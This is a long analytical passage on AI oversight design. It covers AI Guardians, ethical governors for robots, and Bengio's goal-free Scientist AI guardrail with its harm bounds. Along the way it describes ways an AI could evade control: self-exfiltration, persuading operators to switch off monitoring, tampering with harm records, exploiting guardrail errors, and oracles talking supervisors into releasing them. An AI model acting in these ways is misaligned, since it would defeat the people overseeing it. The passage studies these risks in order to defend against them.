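The condition is that the machine could do at least one thing that would be wrong without being a malfunction. Unpredictability alone is not enough, because the other conditions require the machine to sort its options in line with people's expectations. A toaster that electrocutes someone has malfunctioned, and nobody blames it for the death. The manufacturer of an explicitly ethical floor cleaner could promise that it would take such consequences into account, but not that it would never push a toddler down the stairs. If it did, it would need a good excuse. The chess software is like the toaster in this respect. The live referee is more like the floor cleaner, since a referee who lets an illegal move pass has done wrong but isn't broken.

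Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think that machines will need explicit agency because most important norms are too vague and context-sensitive to be much use to anything that cannot reason about them. Their claim is about governed agents, but it extends to controllers because, if some violations are justified, a controller that punishes all of them will punish agents for doing the right thing.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, a paper for the AAMAS conference on multi-agent systems, work out what this would demand of a controller. They imagine two driverless taxis that speed in a 50 km/h zone. One wants to arrive sooner, while the other is carrying a passenger in a medical emergency. A speed camera would record the same violation for both. The paper distinguishes four kinds of intentional violation, each with its own response:

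| Kind of violation | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A taxi speeds to save time | Penalise it and review the monitoring |
| Justified exception | A taxi speeds in a medical emergency | Record the violation and waive or reduce the penalty |
| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post images that a platform bans, to get the ban changed | Penalise it and pass the protest to those who review the rule |
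| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show off that they can afford the fines | Penalise it and ignore it when reviewing the rule |

The controller first works out which norms applied and whether the agent broke any. If the agent's reasons are missing or inconsistent, the controller tries to find them out. It then checks whether any justification is relevant and consistent with both the agent's account of events and reliable evidence. If the justification passes and the enforcement policy allows a waiver, the controller waives or reduces the penalty. Claims that fail the check do not help the agent. Unintentional violations have their own category and often get a milder response, while a violation that fits no other category counts as direct disobedience.

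Slavkovik and colleagues did not test this design, and they acknowledge that it assumes an infallible institution. Most of the design is a fixed procedure, and judgement is needed mainly in a few steps, such as deciding whether a justification is valid. They do not explain how to carry out these steps, so somebody or something still has to decide whether the passenger's chest pain was an emergency.

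Designers can write some exceptions into a rule in advance. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues show how to do this for a Dutch regulation on criminal registers. One paragraph requires the system to log automated retrievals of data, and a later one exempts retrievals that come from a linkage somebody has already reported. The designer merges the two into one rule with more conditions, so the program never has to weigh one paragraph against the other. But the merged rule is hard to maintain, for example when a new law creates an exception to the exception, and merging works only for exceptions that somebody has thought of. In an example from Slavkovik and colleagues, a blind person tells a robot guide dog to go forward because the pedestrian light is green, and the robot backs away because a car is running the red light. A designer could easily add that exception, but could not list every good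 reason for disobeying such an order.

### Rules that nobody can break

Making violations impossible also prevents the justified ones. In *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, Lucy (2024) raises a further objection that would apply even if no violation were justified. He contrasts law with "technological management", Roger Brownsword's term for regimentation through the design of products, places and processes. To slow traffic, a legislature sets a speed limit, announces penalties and enforces them, whereas a technological manager has cars built that cannot exceed the limit.

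Lucy argues that law assumes the people it governs can understand rules, deliberate about them and control their conduct accordingly. He could order the trees in his garden to drop their leaves on 14 October, but that would be silly because trees can do none of these things. A car that cannot speed makes its driver's understanding irrelevant, because the driver doesn't have to know the limit or decide to respect it.

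Lucy accepts that such cars look irresistible, since they would save lives and court costs with no obvious moral drawback. He worries more about technological management replacing whole areas of law. In his thought experiment, self-executing contracts replace contract law, electronic fences police property boundaries, and infallible vehicles and robot surgeons make negligence claims unnecessary. People would no longer decide whether to perform a contract, and they could dispute a boundary only if designers had allowed for it.

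One reply is that people could use their freed time for more fulfilling choices. Lucy doubts this because the companies that develop the technology have shown little respect for their users' agency. Another reply is that agency would only move from people to machines. Lucy's account of agency requires awareness of the world, deliberate engagement with it and some control over one's conduct, but he allows that it covers automated systems, even a program that decides when to turn on the central heating. He answers that people, unlike tools, have value apart from their usefulness, so it matters which of them has the agency.

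Slavkovik and colleagues also warn that designers are tempted to turn norms into constraints once an activity moves online, because constraints are much easier to impose there. But disobedience can be a sign that a rule is bad, and if nobody can disobey, the people who maintain the rule lose that sign.

These arguments support reactive enforcement, but they don't show that the controller must be an agent. An automatic fine from a speed camera respects the driver's choice as much as a fine from a traffic officer does. Reactive enforcement calls for judgement only indirectly, because some drivers who are able to speed will do so for good reasons, and somebody has to listen to those reasons. Lucy's objection also has less force when the governed agent is software. If tools have no value apart from their usefulness, blocking a program's bank transfer doesn't wrong the program, although it may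 frustrate its user.

### Guardians for learning systems

When the governed agent is an AI system, the controller may also have to keep up with it. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, Amitai and Oren Etzioni (2016) argue that people cannot oversee such systems unaided and propose "AI Guardians", AI systems that oversee other AI systems. They give three reasons. First, some AI systems keep learning after their release and may drift from their programmers' guidelines, and no person can follow these changes in real time. Second, the systems are opaque, because companies keep them secret, because most people lack the technical knowledge, or because they have grown too complex even for their own programmers. Third, they make more and more choices on their own. The Etzionis' example is automatic emergency braking, which stops a car without the driver's input and, according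 to complaints, sometimes does so for no good reason.

The article describes several kinds of guardian:

- An *interrogator* investigates after the fact, for example to find out why a company's drones keep crashing.
- An *auditor* reviews decisions, such as the treatments that a hospital's software recommends for patients in intensive care.
- A *monitor* accompanies a system while it learns. A self-driving car might notice that other cars exceed the speed limit and start to imitate them, and the monitor would prevent this.
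- An *enforcer* acts on violations in rare cases. If hackers repeatedly break into a military contractor's computers, it warns the contractor, and if the contractor ignores the warnings, it alerts the contractor's clients or suspends its clearance.
- An *ethics bot* infers a person's moral preferences from their past behaviour and passes them on to the machines that the person owns. It might tell a financial program to invest only in green companies.

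The Etzionis require a guardian to be capable enough that the system it oversees cannot outwit or short-circuit it, though it doesn't have to be more intelligent than that system. They leave the final say with people, who should be able to switch any of these systems off.

The article calls for research and reports no working guardian. Its reasons also support automatic oversight more clearly than they support oversight by an agent. A mechanical speed limiter would stop a car from speeding no matter what the car had learned from other drivers. The Etzionis cite the household circuit breaker as a guardian much less sophisticated than what it guards.

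How capable a guardian has to be depends on where its evidence comes from. Appliances cannot bypass a breaker because all their current passes through it. But if an auditor relies on a hospital system's own explanations, a system that had learned to write plausible ones could satisfy a simple checklist. To catch it, the auditor would need to notice what was missing and look for evidence elsewhere. The Etzionis also want guardians to be lenient, because learning systems need latitude, and to step in only when a system strays "unduly" from its guidelines, but "unduly" has at least as much open texture as "vehicle".

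### Two governors for robots

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a controller that applies moral and legal rules to armed robots. The governor is a separate module between the part of the robot that plans its actions and the parts that carry them out. When a plan involves lethal force, the governor checks it against constraints that its designers derived from the laws of war and the rules of engagement and wrote in a formal logic. If the plan breaks a constraint, the governor intervenes, notifies the planner so that it can make another plan, and warns the human operator of a possible violation.

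In an interview with Robohub, a robotics news site, Arkin said that much of this work relies on first-order predicate logic, a standard logic for statements about objects and their properties, and that the reasoning needn't be deep because so many of the rules are explicit. But some parts of the laws of war are not explicit. They require that harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and somebody has to turn "excessive" into something a program can compute.

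Arkin and colleagues built and demonstrated a prototype but did not report any use in the field. Hyman, a technology journalist, writes that the design would send a message to military lawyers for later review, which Arkin hoped would discourage soldiers from ordering illegal attacks. Arkin did not know whether the US Department of Defense intended to use the system.

A second line of work concerns robots that protect people nearby. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) studies a governor that predicts the consequences of a robot's options and removes the less ethical options. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) develops the idea into a separate ethical layer on top of the robot's ordinary control system. The layer simulates what would happen under each plan. According to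 the paper's supplement, it then compares the results by how far the human would be from danger, how far the robot would be from its objective, and how far the robot would be from danger. The layer can also generate plans itself, whereas Arkin's governor leaves that to the planner.

Bremner and colleagues programmed the reasoning part of this layer as a belief-desire-intention agent. Its beliefs are statements it currently treats as true, its desires are states it is meant to bring about, and its intentions are the plans it has adopted. This structure makes it easy to log each reasoning step in what they call an ethical black box, so that people can later see why the robot acted as it did.

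They tested the layer on small humanoid NAO robots. One robot played the part of a human, and the layer controlled the other. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2019) also published files for checking the program with AJPF, a model checker for agent programs, which explores every path a program can take within a model of its surroundings and tests whether a given property holds on all of them. In the supplement, they argue informally that the three comparisons are consistent, so that the layer cannot, for instance, rank one plan both above and below another on some distance. The robot experiments show that the layer works on real hardware. The model checking concerns the layer's reasoning, and would not reveal a simulation that predicted people's movements badly. A robot playing a human may also be much easier to predict than a human.

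### Whether judgement makes an agent

The program in the ethical layer has beliefs and desires in a technical sense, but it isn't clear that this makes it an agent in the thick sense. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues would probably say it doesn't. For them, a machine is only implicitly ethical if a theory predicts its conduct so well that the manufacturer can offer the theory as a guarantee. They put a vehicle with Arkin's governor in that category, along with an earlier system that Dennis and others had formally verified. On this definition, a controller is less plausibly an explicit ethical agent the more completely engineers prove that it will behave correctly.

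A more general objection is that judgement and agency are different things. A program that examines X-rays for fractures applies a term with unclear edges, and may do it well, without wanting anything. Even weighing reasons need not involve aims. Slavkovik and colleagues offer a model of how an agent could decide whether to disobey. For any two options $a$ and $b$, the agent adds up the weights of the reasons in favour of choosing $a$ over $b$, written $JW(a \parallel b)$, and the weights with which reasons count against choosing $b$ over $a$, written $RW(a \parallel b)$. Option $a$ is acceptable against $b$ if

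$$JW(a \parallel b) \geq RW(b \parallel a)$$

In their example, an agent can obey a platform's ban on explicit images or openly post pictures that teach breast self-examination. The reasons for posting, such as public health and the chance of reform, have a total weight of 8. The reasons against, such as losing the account, have a weight of 3, so posting is acceptable. It is also required, because the reasons against obeying have a weight of 5 and the reasons for obeying only 4. Somebody had to choose these numbers, but a calculator could then work out the verdict. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues similarly argue that machines that maximise a utility someone has given them do no ethical reasoning of their own. So one can accept everything Hart and Fuller wrote about interpretation and still hold that a controller needs only a skilled classifier and a fixed mechanism to carry out the response.

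Defenders of the agent view can reply that a classifier needs a case to classify, and that a controller has to choose when to look, what to ask and how to respond. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues show how many choices this involves. Some checks use so few resources that the controller can run them at any time. Others use too many, so it has to run them when the system is quiet, on a schedule or at random. The controller has to refer some questions, such as whether an entry in a criminal register is correct, to a person with other sources of information. It also can't see some violations, such as a secret message between auctioneers, so it has to find other signs of them.

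But designers can make many of these choices in advance, as they did for the automatic chess referee. In another example from Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues, a program detects that someone has begun to assign an organ to a patient without checking that the two are compatible. Without making any choices itself, the program stops the assignment, informs the board, records the incident, waits for the compatibility check and then lets the assignment continue.

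The steps of an investigation are much harder to specify in advance. To find out whether a taxi had a medical emergency on board, a controller might ask the taxi's operator, then the hospital, and then, if their accounts conflict, the passenger. Each question depends on the previous answer, and somebody may be lying. A system that can do this chooses its actions based on what it takes to be true and what it is trying to find out, which makes it an agent and not just a classifier.

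The controller could still be a limited kind of agent. An investigator has to work out for itself how to reach its goal, like Verhagen's plan-autonomous agents, but it does not need the freedom to give up that goal. This limit is harder to enforce if the controller can excuse justified violations. A controller that waives a fine because of a medical emergency takes the same action as one that waives it as a favour to the driver, so somebody has to examine the controller's reasons to tell the two cases apart.

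## The case for a predictor that has no goals

A controller that waives a fine as a favour must want something, if only to please the driver. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has worked with colleagues on a system that would know as much as a good investigator but have no goals. Asked whether the passenger in the speeding taxi had a medical emergency, it would give a probability, with no reason to prefer one answer to another. A short program could then decide whether to waive the fine, for example by waiving it whenever the probability is above one half.

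Bengio accepts that recognising a violation can take a lot of intelligence. But like the defenders of fixed mechanisms, he wants the controller to have no aims except those its designers wrote down.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. It consists of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system could help human scientists, or help researchers build more capable AI safely. It could also serve as a guardrail that checks what an AI agent proposes to do.

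Suppose an agent managing a company's computers tries to delete a folder of old backups. Before the command runs, a program queries the inference machine for the probability that the deletion would destroy customers' data. If the probability exceeds a threshold that people chose, the program blocks the command. Whereas a rule checker like Progent's would need a rule about deleting folders, this guardrail needs only a description of the harm, so it can also assess actions that nobody thought to list.

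Bengio and his colleagues don't want an agent in this role because a capable agent may try to stay switched on and gain power, which are useful for almost any goal. They also think current training methods can produce goals by accident. Language models learn to imitate human text, which may teach them human drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for answers that people like, and flattery and deception can earn that reward.

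The predictor would have to know a lot. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio thinks a guardrail should be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. The Etzionis asked for less, namely a guardian that the other system cannot outwit. (Control theory has a related result, the good regulator theorem, about a controller's model of what it controls.)

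### Keeping goals out

The 2025 plan for preventing goals included a training objective that doesn't depend on interaction with the real world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop this in much more detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They want the predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities you get by giving each theory an initial weight (the prior) and updating those weights on a fixed body of data. The prior and the data determine the answers, so nobody's wishes about the outcome affect them.

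The training data must separate facts from claims. Measurements, proofs and program outputs count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as something somebody said. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and the predictor would have to estimate separately whether that is true. Similarly, if a character in a story begs not to be switched off, the predictor should treat the plea as evidence about the story and not imitate it.

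Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it must not favour a predictor because of what its answers bring about. Developers can train the predictor to forecast consequences, but they can't reward it for causing them. They also can't release several versions and keep the one whose forecasts turned out best, because that version may have made its forecasts come true. They can use what happens after release only as data for a later training run. The predictor also keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

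### A bound on the probability of harm

A predictor without goals can still be wrong about the world. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for an upper limit on the true probability of harm that a guardrail could calculate without knowing which theory of the world is true. They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom, nobody knows which, has the correct theory. If the committee averages its members' estimates, the majority can outweigh the member who is right. It could instead adopt the most pessimistic estimate, but then one member with a far-fetched theory could block everything. They propose taking pessimistic theories seriously in proportion to how plausible they are.

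Let $\tau$ be a theory, $D$ the data so far, $x$ the proposed action with its context, and $H=1$ the event that harm occurs. The guardrail looks for the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm:

$$\tilde\tau \in \arg\max_{\tau}\; P(\tau \mid D)\,P(H=1 \mid x,\tau,D)$$

If $\tau^*$ is the true theory, then once there are enough data,

$$P(H=1 \mid x,\tau^*,D)\ \leq\ P(H=1 \mid x,\tilde\tau,D)$$

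In words, the true probability of harm is no higher than the one that the cautious theory $\tilde\tau$ predicts. The proof assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that no two theories are equivalent, and that the theories are countable, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It also assumes that the true theory is among them and starts with a weight above zero. Countability is a fairly mild condition, since the theories that finite computer programs can express are countable, but it is much harder to be sure that the true theory is on the list.

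In the backup example, there might be three theories:

| Theory | Weight given the data | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file in the folder has a copy elsewhere | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Some files exist only in this folder | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| The program that stores customers' orders still uses the folder | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |

The products add up to 0.102, which is the average probability of harm. The theory that some files exist only in this folder has the highest product, so the cautious estimate is 0.20. With a threshold of 0.15, a guardrail that used the average would allow the deletion, while one that used the cautious estimate would block it.

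But if the order program does use the folder, the true probability of harm is 0.90, far above the cautious estimate. The result holds only after enough data, without specifying how much, so this case doesn't contradict it. With more data, the true theory would gain weight and eventually have the highest product.

An agent's observations are also not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case Bengio and colleagues prove a bound that holds from the start, but only with a certain probability. The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Call the theories it keeps $I^\alpha$. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the true theory's weight before any data, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

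$$P(H=1 \mid x,\tau^*,D)\ \leq\ \max_{\tau \in I^\alpha} P(H=1 \mid x,\tau,D)$$

for every action at every time. This works because data rarely count heavily against the truth. The chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below $\delta$ times its starting weight is at most $\delta$.

Suppose the three theories about the backups started with equal weights and the company wants 90% confidence, so $\delta$ is 0.1. Then $\alpha$ must be below about 0.033. With $\alpha$ at 0.03, the guardrail keeps all three theories, and the bound is 0.90. At 0.1, it drops the theory about the order program, and the bound falls to 0.20, but the guarantee holds with only 70% probability. With a thousand equally weighted theories, 90% confidence would require an $\alpha$ below 0.0001. In practice nobody knows the true theory's starting weight, so nobody can check that $\alpha$ is small enough.

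Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails of this kind on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, which exploded if a single payout was too high. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. It rarely rejected anything when $\alpha$ was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the plain average. The simulation therefore gives little reason to prefer the bound to the average in practice, even though the true theory was always among those considered. The researchers list limiting excessive caution as an open problem. Another is that a real guardrail would estimate these quantities with a neural network, whose errors the agent might learn to exploit.

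### Effects of vetoes and forecasts

Blocking an action also has effects. If a guardrail stops an agent from closing a valve at a chemical plant, a tank may overflow. The 2026 design takes account of this by comparing the predicted probability of harm, $Q(H)$, if the system releases an output with the probability if it withholds the output. It withholds the output when

$$\operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{release}) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \text{withhold}) \ \geq\ \text{threshold}$$

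where $\operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. An increase from 1% to 2% counts as 0.70 on this scale, but an increase from 50% to 51% counts as only 0.04, so the rule is strictest about outputs that multiply a small risk. If the predictor foresees the overflow, the guardrail lets the agent close the valve.

However, the comparison doesn't help when both options are dangerous and somebody has to find a third. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the conservative choice. When withholding is also risky, they think the threshold needs a separate analysis and an agent needs a safe default.

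They also don't deny that the guardrail acts. The predictor only supplies numbers, but the rule that uses them is designed to respond to consequences, so the whole controller is an agent, at least in the thin sense, even if the predictor is not. The controller's aim is in a short piece of code that people can read, while the predictor, which is hard to understand, has no aim. This seems a good answer to the objection, provided that the predictor's estimates are honest. If they weren't, the predictor could steer an agent by overstating the risks of all its plans but one.

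Forecasts can also affect the world. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) discusses "oracles", AI systems that can affect the world only through their answers, and warns that a skilled one might persuade its supervisors to give it more control. In informal role-playing experiments, people who played the oracle persuaded others to release them surprisingly often. One of the paper's remedies is to let the oracle choose only from a limited set of answers that people believe are safe. A guardrail that can answer only "allow" or "block" comes close to this and has little ability to persuade anyone.

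Even an honest forecast can make itself true. Suppose a bank's depositors follow a predictor's forecasts. If it forecasts a 2% chance of collapse, they stay calm, and the forecast is accurate. If it forecasts 90%, they rush to withdraw their money, which makes that forecast accurate too. A predictor trained only for accuracy could give either forecast, and the one it gave would determine how likely the bank was to collapse.

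In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the predictor about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. That removes the incentive to steer, but depositors live in a world where the forecast is public. The 2026 design instead treats the release of a forecast as an event whose effects the predictor must take into account. A forecast $q$ of an event $y$ in context $x$ is consistent if

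$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ \text{do}(\text{release } q)\big)$$

that is, if the predictor would still give the probability $q$ after the release of $q$. Both forecasts about the bank pass this test. The surrounding program then chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a preference for the forecast that leads to less harm. The choice still affects the bank, but people have set the criteria for it in advance.

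### Whether training could produce a hidden goal

To predict a chess grandmaster's moves, a predictor has to find strong moves, which probably takes some kind of search. Searching for strong moves is not the same as wanting to win, but training for very accurate prediction might produce a network that searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. Such a network could predict accurately most of the time and understate the risk of the few actions that served its goal.

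Bengio and colleagues don't claim that this is impossible. They argue that it is very unlikely for harms that take many steps, such as a system copying itself to outside servers and persuading its operators to turn off monitoring. To bring about such a harm, a predictor would have to understate many risks in ways that fit together. Among all the predictors with a given overall error, they expect only a tiny fraction to have this pattern of mistakes. Training gives no reward for consequences, so it has no direct reason to favour that fraction. Their main theorem is

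$$\Pr(\text{training yields a dangerous predictor})\ \leq\ C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

where $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors at any level of error before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can multiply that fraction.

Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might take 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction of predictors that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

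The theorem doesn't require independence, but the tiny number is correct only if the mistakes are independent, and the objection is that they aren't. A network with a hidden goal would make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason, so multiplying the probabilities of separate mistakes can't show how often training produces such a network. The theorem doesn't show this either, because it follows by simple algebra once one grants that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is finite, and it is reassuring only if both quantities are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can in practice compute either quantity directly. They propose searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar levels of error. Finding many would refute the claim that such predictors are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

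The design has two further defences. A meaningful share of the training questions must be about harm, so that understating risks increases the predictor's measured error. The system can also explain an answer through statements in ordinary language, and the predictor assigns each one a probability. A plausible explanation that doesn't support the answer should then show up as an inconsistency. But a network might also represent information that never appears in these statements. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report such information "eliciting latent knowledge", and Bengio and his colleagues think this design only partly solves it.

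### Goals that people add

A simple program can turn a good predictor into an agent. The program lists some possible actions, uses the predictor to identify the one likely to make the most money, carries it out and repeats the process. The combined system has the goal of making money even though the predictor has no goal, and its plans are as good as the predictor's forecasts.

Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees don't rule this out, and they exclude deliberate misuse from their argument. In their designs, people could audit any program that acts, and the guardrail would check its actions. But that wouldn't stop someone who got hold of the predictor and left out the guardrail. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) reports that Bengio said in an interview that even a safe method could be misused, so it also needs strong governance.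 The objection is a good reason to restrict access to the predictor, but it doesn't show that a guardrail needs goals of its own.

People also have to define the harm that the guardrail should prevent. Bengio and colleagues leave this to the designers and call it a very difficult normative question. They think the definition needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail, not the predictor's aims. But the agent that the guardrail constrains may have aims, and may find damaging actions that the definition doesn't cover.

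The predictor can help with vague definitions, since it can spread its probability over several readings of a word. It could estimate a 60% chance that a court would call an electric scooter a vehicle, without having to decide whether it is one. But Hart thought that a good decision also depends on what the law ought to be, and Bengio and his colleagues promise accuracy only for claims that are definitely true or false. Whoever writes the definition and sets the threshold has to make that judgment about what the law ought to be.

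Another difficulty is that, as long as the records of harm are correct, the theory that $H$ means "harm occurred" fits the data exactly as well as the theory that $H$ means "someone recorded harm". If the guardrail relied on the second theory, an agent could do damage and alter the records to hide it. Bengio and colleagues show that if $\alpha$ is small enough, the guardrail will very probably keep both theories until the first time the records are wrong. It could then block the first attempt at tampering, if the true theory counts tampering as harm.

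The threshold matters even if the predictor is perfect. In the slot machine experiment, one guardrail used the true theory, but explosions were still common when it allowed actions with up to a 10% chance of causing one. Over 25 actions, each with a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion is $1-0.9^{25}$, or about 93%. The 2026 design therefore has one threshold for each release and another for the whole period of use. Its designers have not worked out how to derive the first from the second, and somebody needs the authority to set both.

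### What LawZero has built

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. TRT World puts its initial funding at \$30 million and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* puts it at \$40 million. The two figures may be the same sum in US and Canadian dollars.

The published case for Scientist AI is still mostly theoretical. The 2024 paper, some of whose authors now work at LawZero, contains proofs and the slot machine simulation. The 2025 paper is a research plan. The 2026 paper offers a formal argument but no trained predictor. It also lacks an algorithm for sorting the training data into observations and claims, a step the rest of the design depends on. In its press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments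 to test those assumptions. It also says it is working on extensions that would act as agents.

Later in July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI at scale. Bengio and his colleagues don't plan to start from an existing language model, because their guarantees depend on training the predictor only on data sorted in this way. If a guardrail has to be as smart as the agent it monitors, training one from scratch could cost about as much as training the most advanced AI systems. TRT World quotes Bengio as saying that LawZero first wants to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training on that scale.

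## What a controller must know to recognise a violation

A circuit breaker costs a few dollars, while a guardrail as smart as the agent it monitors could cost as much as the most advanced AI systems. How much a controller must know to recognise a violation determines which of the two it has to resemble. This is the first point on which the three views disagree. Defenders of fixed mechanisms think a controller can know very little. Defenders of the other two views think many rules require it to know far more, but they disagree about whether a system that knows so much has to be an agent.

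### Ashby's law of requisite variety

A controller that keeps agents within a rule is one kind of regulator, a system that keeps something within set limits. In the 1950s the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby stated the law of requisite variety, which concerns how many different responses a regulator needs. "Variety" here means the number of possibilities.

Suppose a unit that can heat or cool has to keep a room comfortable in three kinds of weather:

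| Weather | Unit heats | Unit stays off | Unit cools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | Comfortable | Cold | Very cold |
| Mild | Hot | Comfortable | Cold |
| Hot | Very hot | Hot | Comfortable |

With all three responses, the unit can keep the room comfortable in any weather. If it can't cool, the room will be hot on hot days. If it has only one setting, the three kinds of weather produce three different temperatures. In each column of the table, different weather always leads to a different result. Whenever that is so,

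$$\text{number of outcomes} \;\geq\; \frac{\text{number of disturbances}}{\text{number of responses}}$$

The disturbances are what the regulator has to cope with, in this case the weather. With three disturbances and two responses, there must be at least two outcomes, so at least one is unwanted.

The unit's sensor also needs enough variety. If its thermometer shows only "cold" or "not cold", the unit has to treat mild and hot days alike, so its ability to cool is of little use.

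Under Ashby's law, only differences that affect the outcome matter. A household may plug in hundreds of appliances, but its circuit breaker only has to distinguish too much current from a safe amount. Similarly, a controller that approves or blocks an agent's actions needs only those two responses, however complicated the agent is. It could prevent every violation by blocking everything, and it needs to approve actions only to let useful ones through. Ashby's law therefore sets a low requirement for such a controller, but it doesn't cover how hard it is to work out which response a case calls for. Checking whether a contract is fraudulent is usually harder than checking whether a door is open, although both questions have two possible answers.

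### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem that seems to require much more, in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". If that is right, a controller would have to contain a model of the agent it governs, and a very capable agent might need a very capable controller.

In Conant and Ashby's proof, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine the outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure unpredictability by entropy, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes spread more evenly over more possibilities. Suppose that in the same weather the unit sometimes heats and sometimes stays off, with different results. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever result is more common overall.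 So the best regulator produces a single outcome in each state of the system.

Two responses might still produce the same outcome. If the unit had two identical heaters, it could toss a coin to choose between them. Conant and Ashby set such variation aside as unnecessary complexity. What remains is a regulator whose response $r$ is a function of the system's state $s$:

$$r = h(s)$$

For the unit, the function $h$ maps cold weather to heating, mild weather to staying off, and hot weather to cooling. In the theorem, "model" means only this function.

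Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, object that the proof covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex, so it doesn't show that every good regulator is a model. The unit that tosses a coin, for example, keeps the room as comfortable as any other, but its response isn't a function of the weather. Virgo and colleagues credit earlier blog posts by John Baez and John Wentworth with the same point.

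The slogan also suggests a richer model than the proof establishes. If a house is so well insulated that the room is always comfortable with the unit off, the best function assigns "off" to all weather. That function counts as a model of the weather, although nobody could learn anything about the weather from it. The proof also assumes that the regulator can respond to the system's true state. An inspector usually has to infer that state from incomplete evidence, and this inference is the part of the job that seems to need knowledge.

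### Being a model and having one

Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem and define a model differently. For Conant and Ashby, a regulator *is* a model if it behaves like a simplified version of the system. In the newer theorem, a regulator *has* a model if an observer can interpret its internal states as beliefs about its environment, and those beliefs change with the evidence in a consistent way.

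The observer first chooses a good set $G$, which contains the acceptable combinations of the regulator's state $x$ and the environment's state $y$. A regulator is good if some part of $G$, called $R$, has at least one combination in it and is such that the system never leaves $R$ once it is inside. The beliefs are then

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\}$$

When the regulator is in state $x$, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany $x$ in $R$.

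Suppose a thermostat should keep a room between 19 and 25 °C. The room warms by one degree a minute with the heater on and cools by one degree a minute with it off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 20 degrees and off at 24. Once the temperature is between 20 and 24, it stays there, between 20 and 23 when the heater is on and between 21 and 24 when it is off. "On" and "off" are the thermostat's only internal states, so those last two ranges are its beliefs. If the thermometer reads 22 while the heater is on, the thermostat stays in the same state and its belief is still "20 to 23". A person who saw the reading would know more, but the theorem allows a regulator to discard information it doesn't need.

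Virgo and colleagues accept that some of these models are trivial. A doorstop that holds a door open is a good regulator, but it has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs depend on each new clue. Every good regulator has a model in this sense, but the theorem sets no minimum on how much the regulator must know.

The execution monitor that forbids sending messages after reading a secret file is much like the thermostat. An observer can interpret its two states as the beliefs "the program has read no secret file" and "the program may know a secret".

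An AI judge, a language model that decides whether some conduct breaks a rule, is closer to the detective. Its computation depends on many details of the record it reads of an agent's conduct. But the theorem applies to regulators that, once properly started, never let the system leave the good set. AI judges miss violations, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they have an accurate model of what they judge, and we have to measure how much they know.

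### Whether a model brings aims with it

In the framework of Virgo and colleagues, beliefs and goals come from different places. Any set of combinations that the system never leaves yields consistent beliefs, whether or not anyone thinks those combinations are good. The goals come in only when the observer chooses $G$. If $\phi(x)$ contains the environment states that the observer counts as acceptable when the regulator is in state $x$, then a good regulator must satisfy

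$$\psi(x) \subseteq \phi(x)$$

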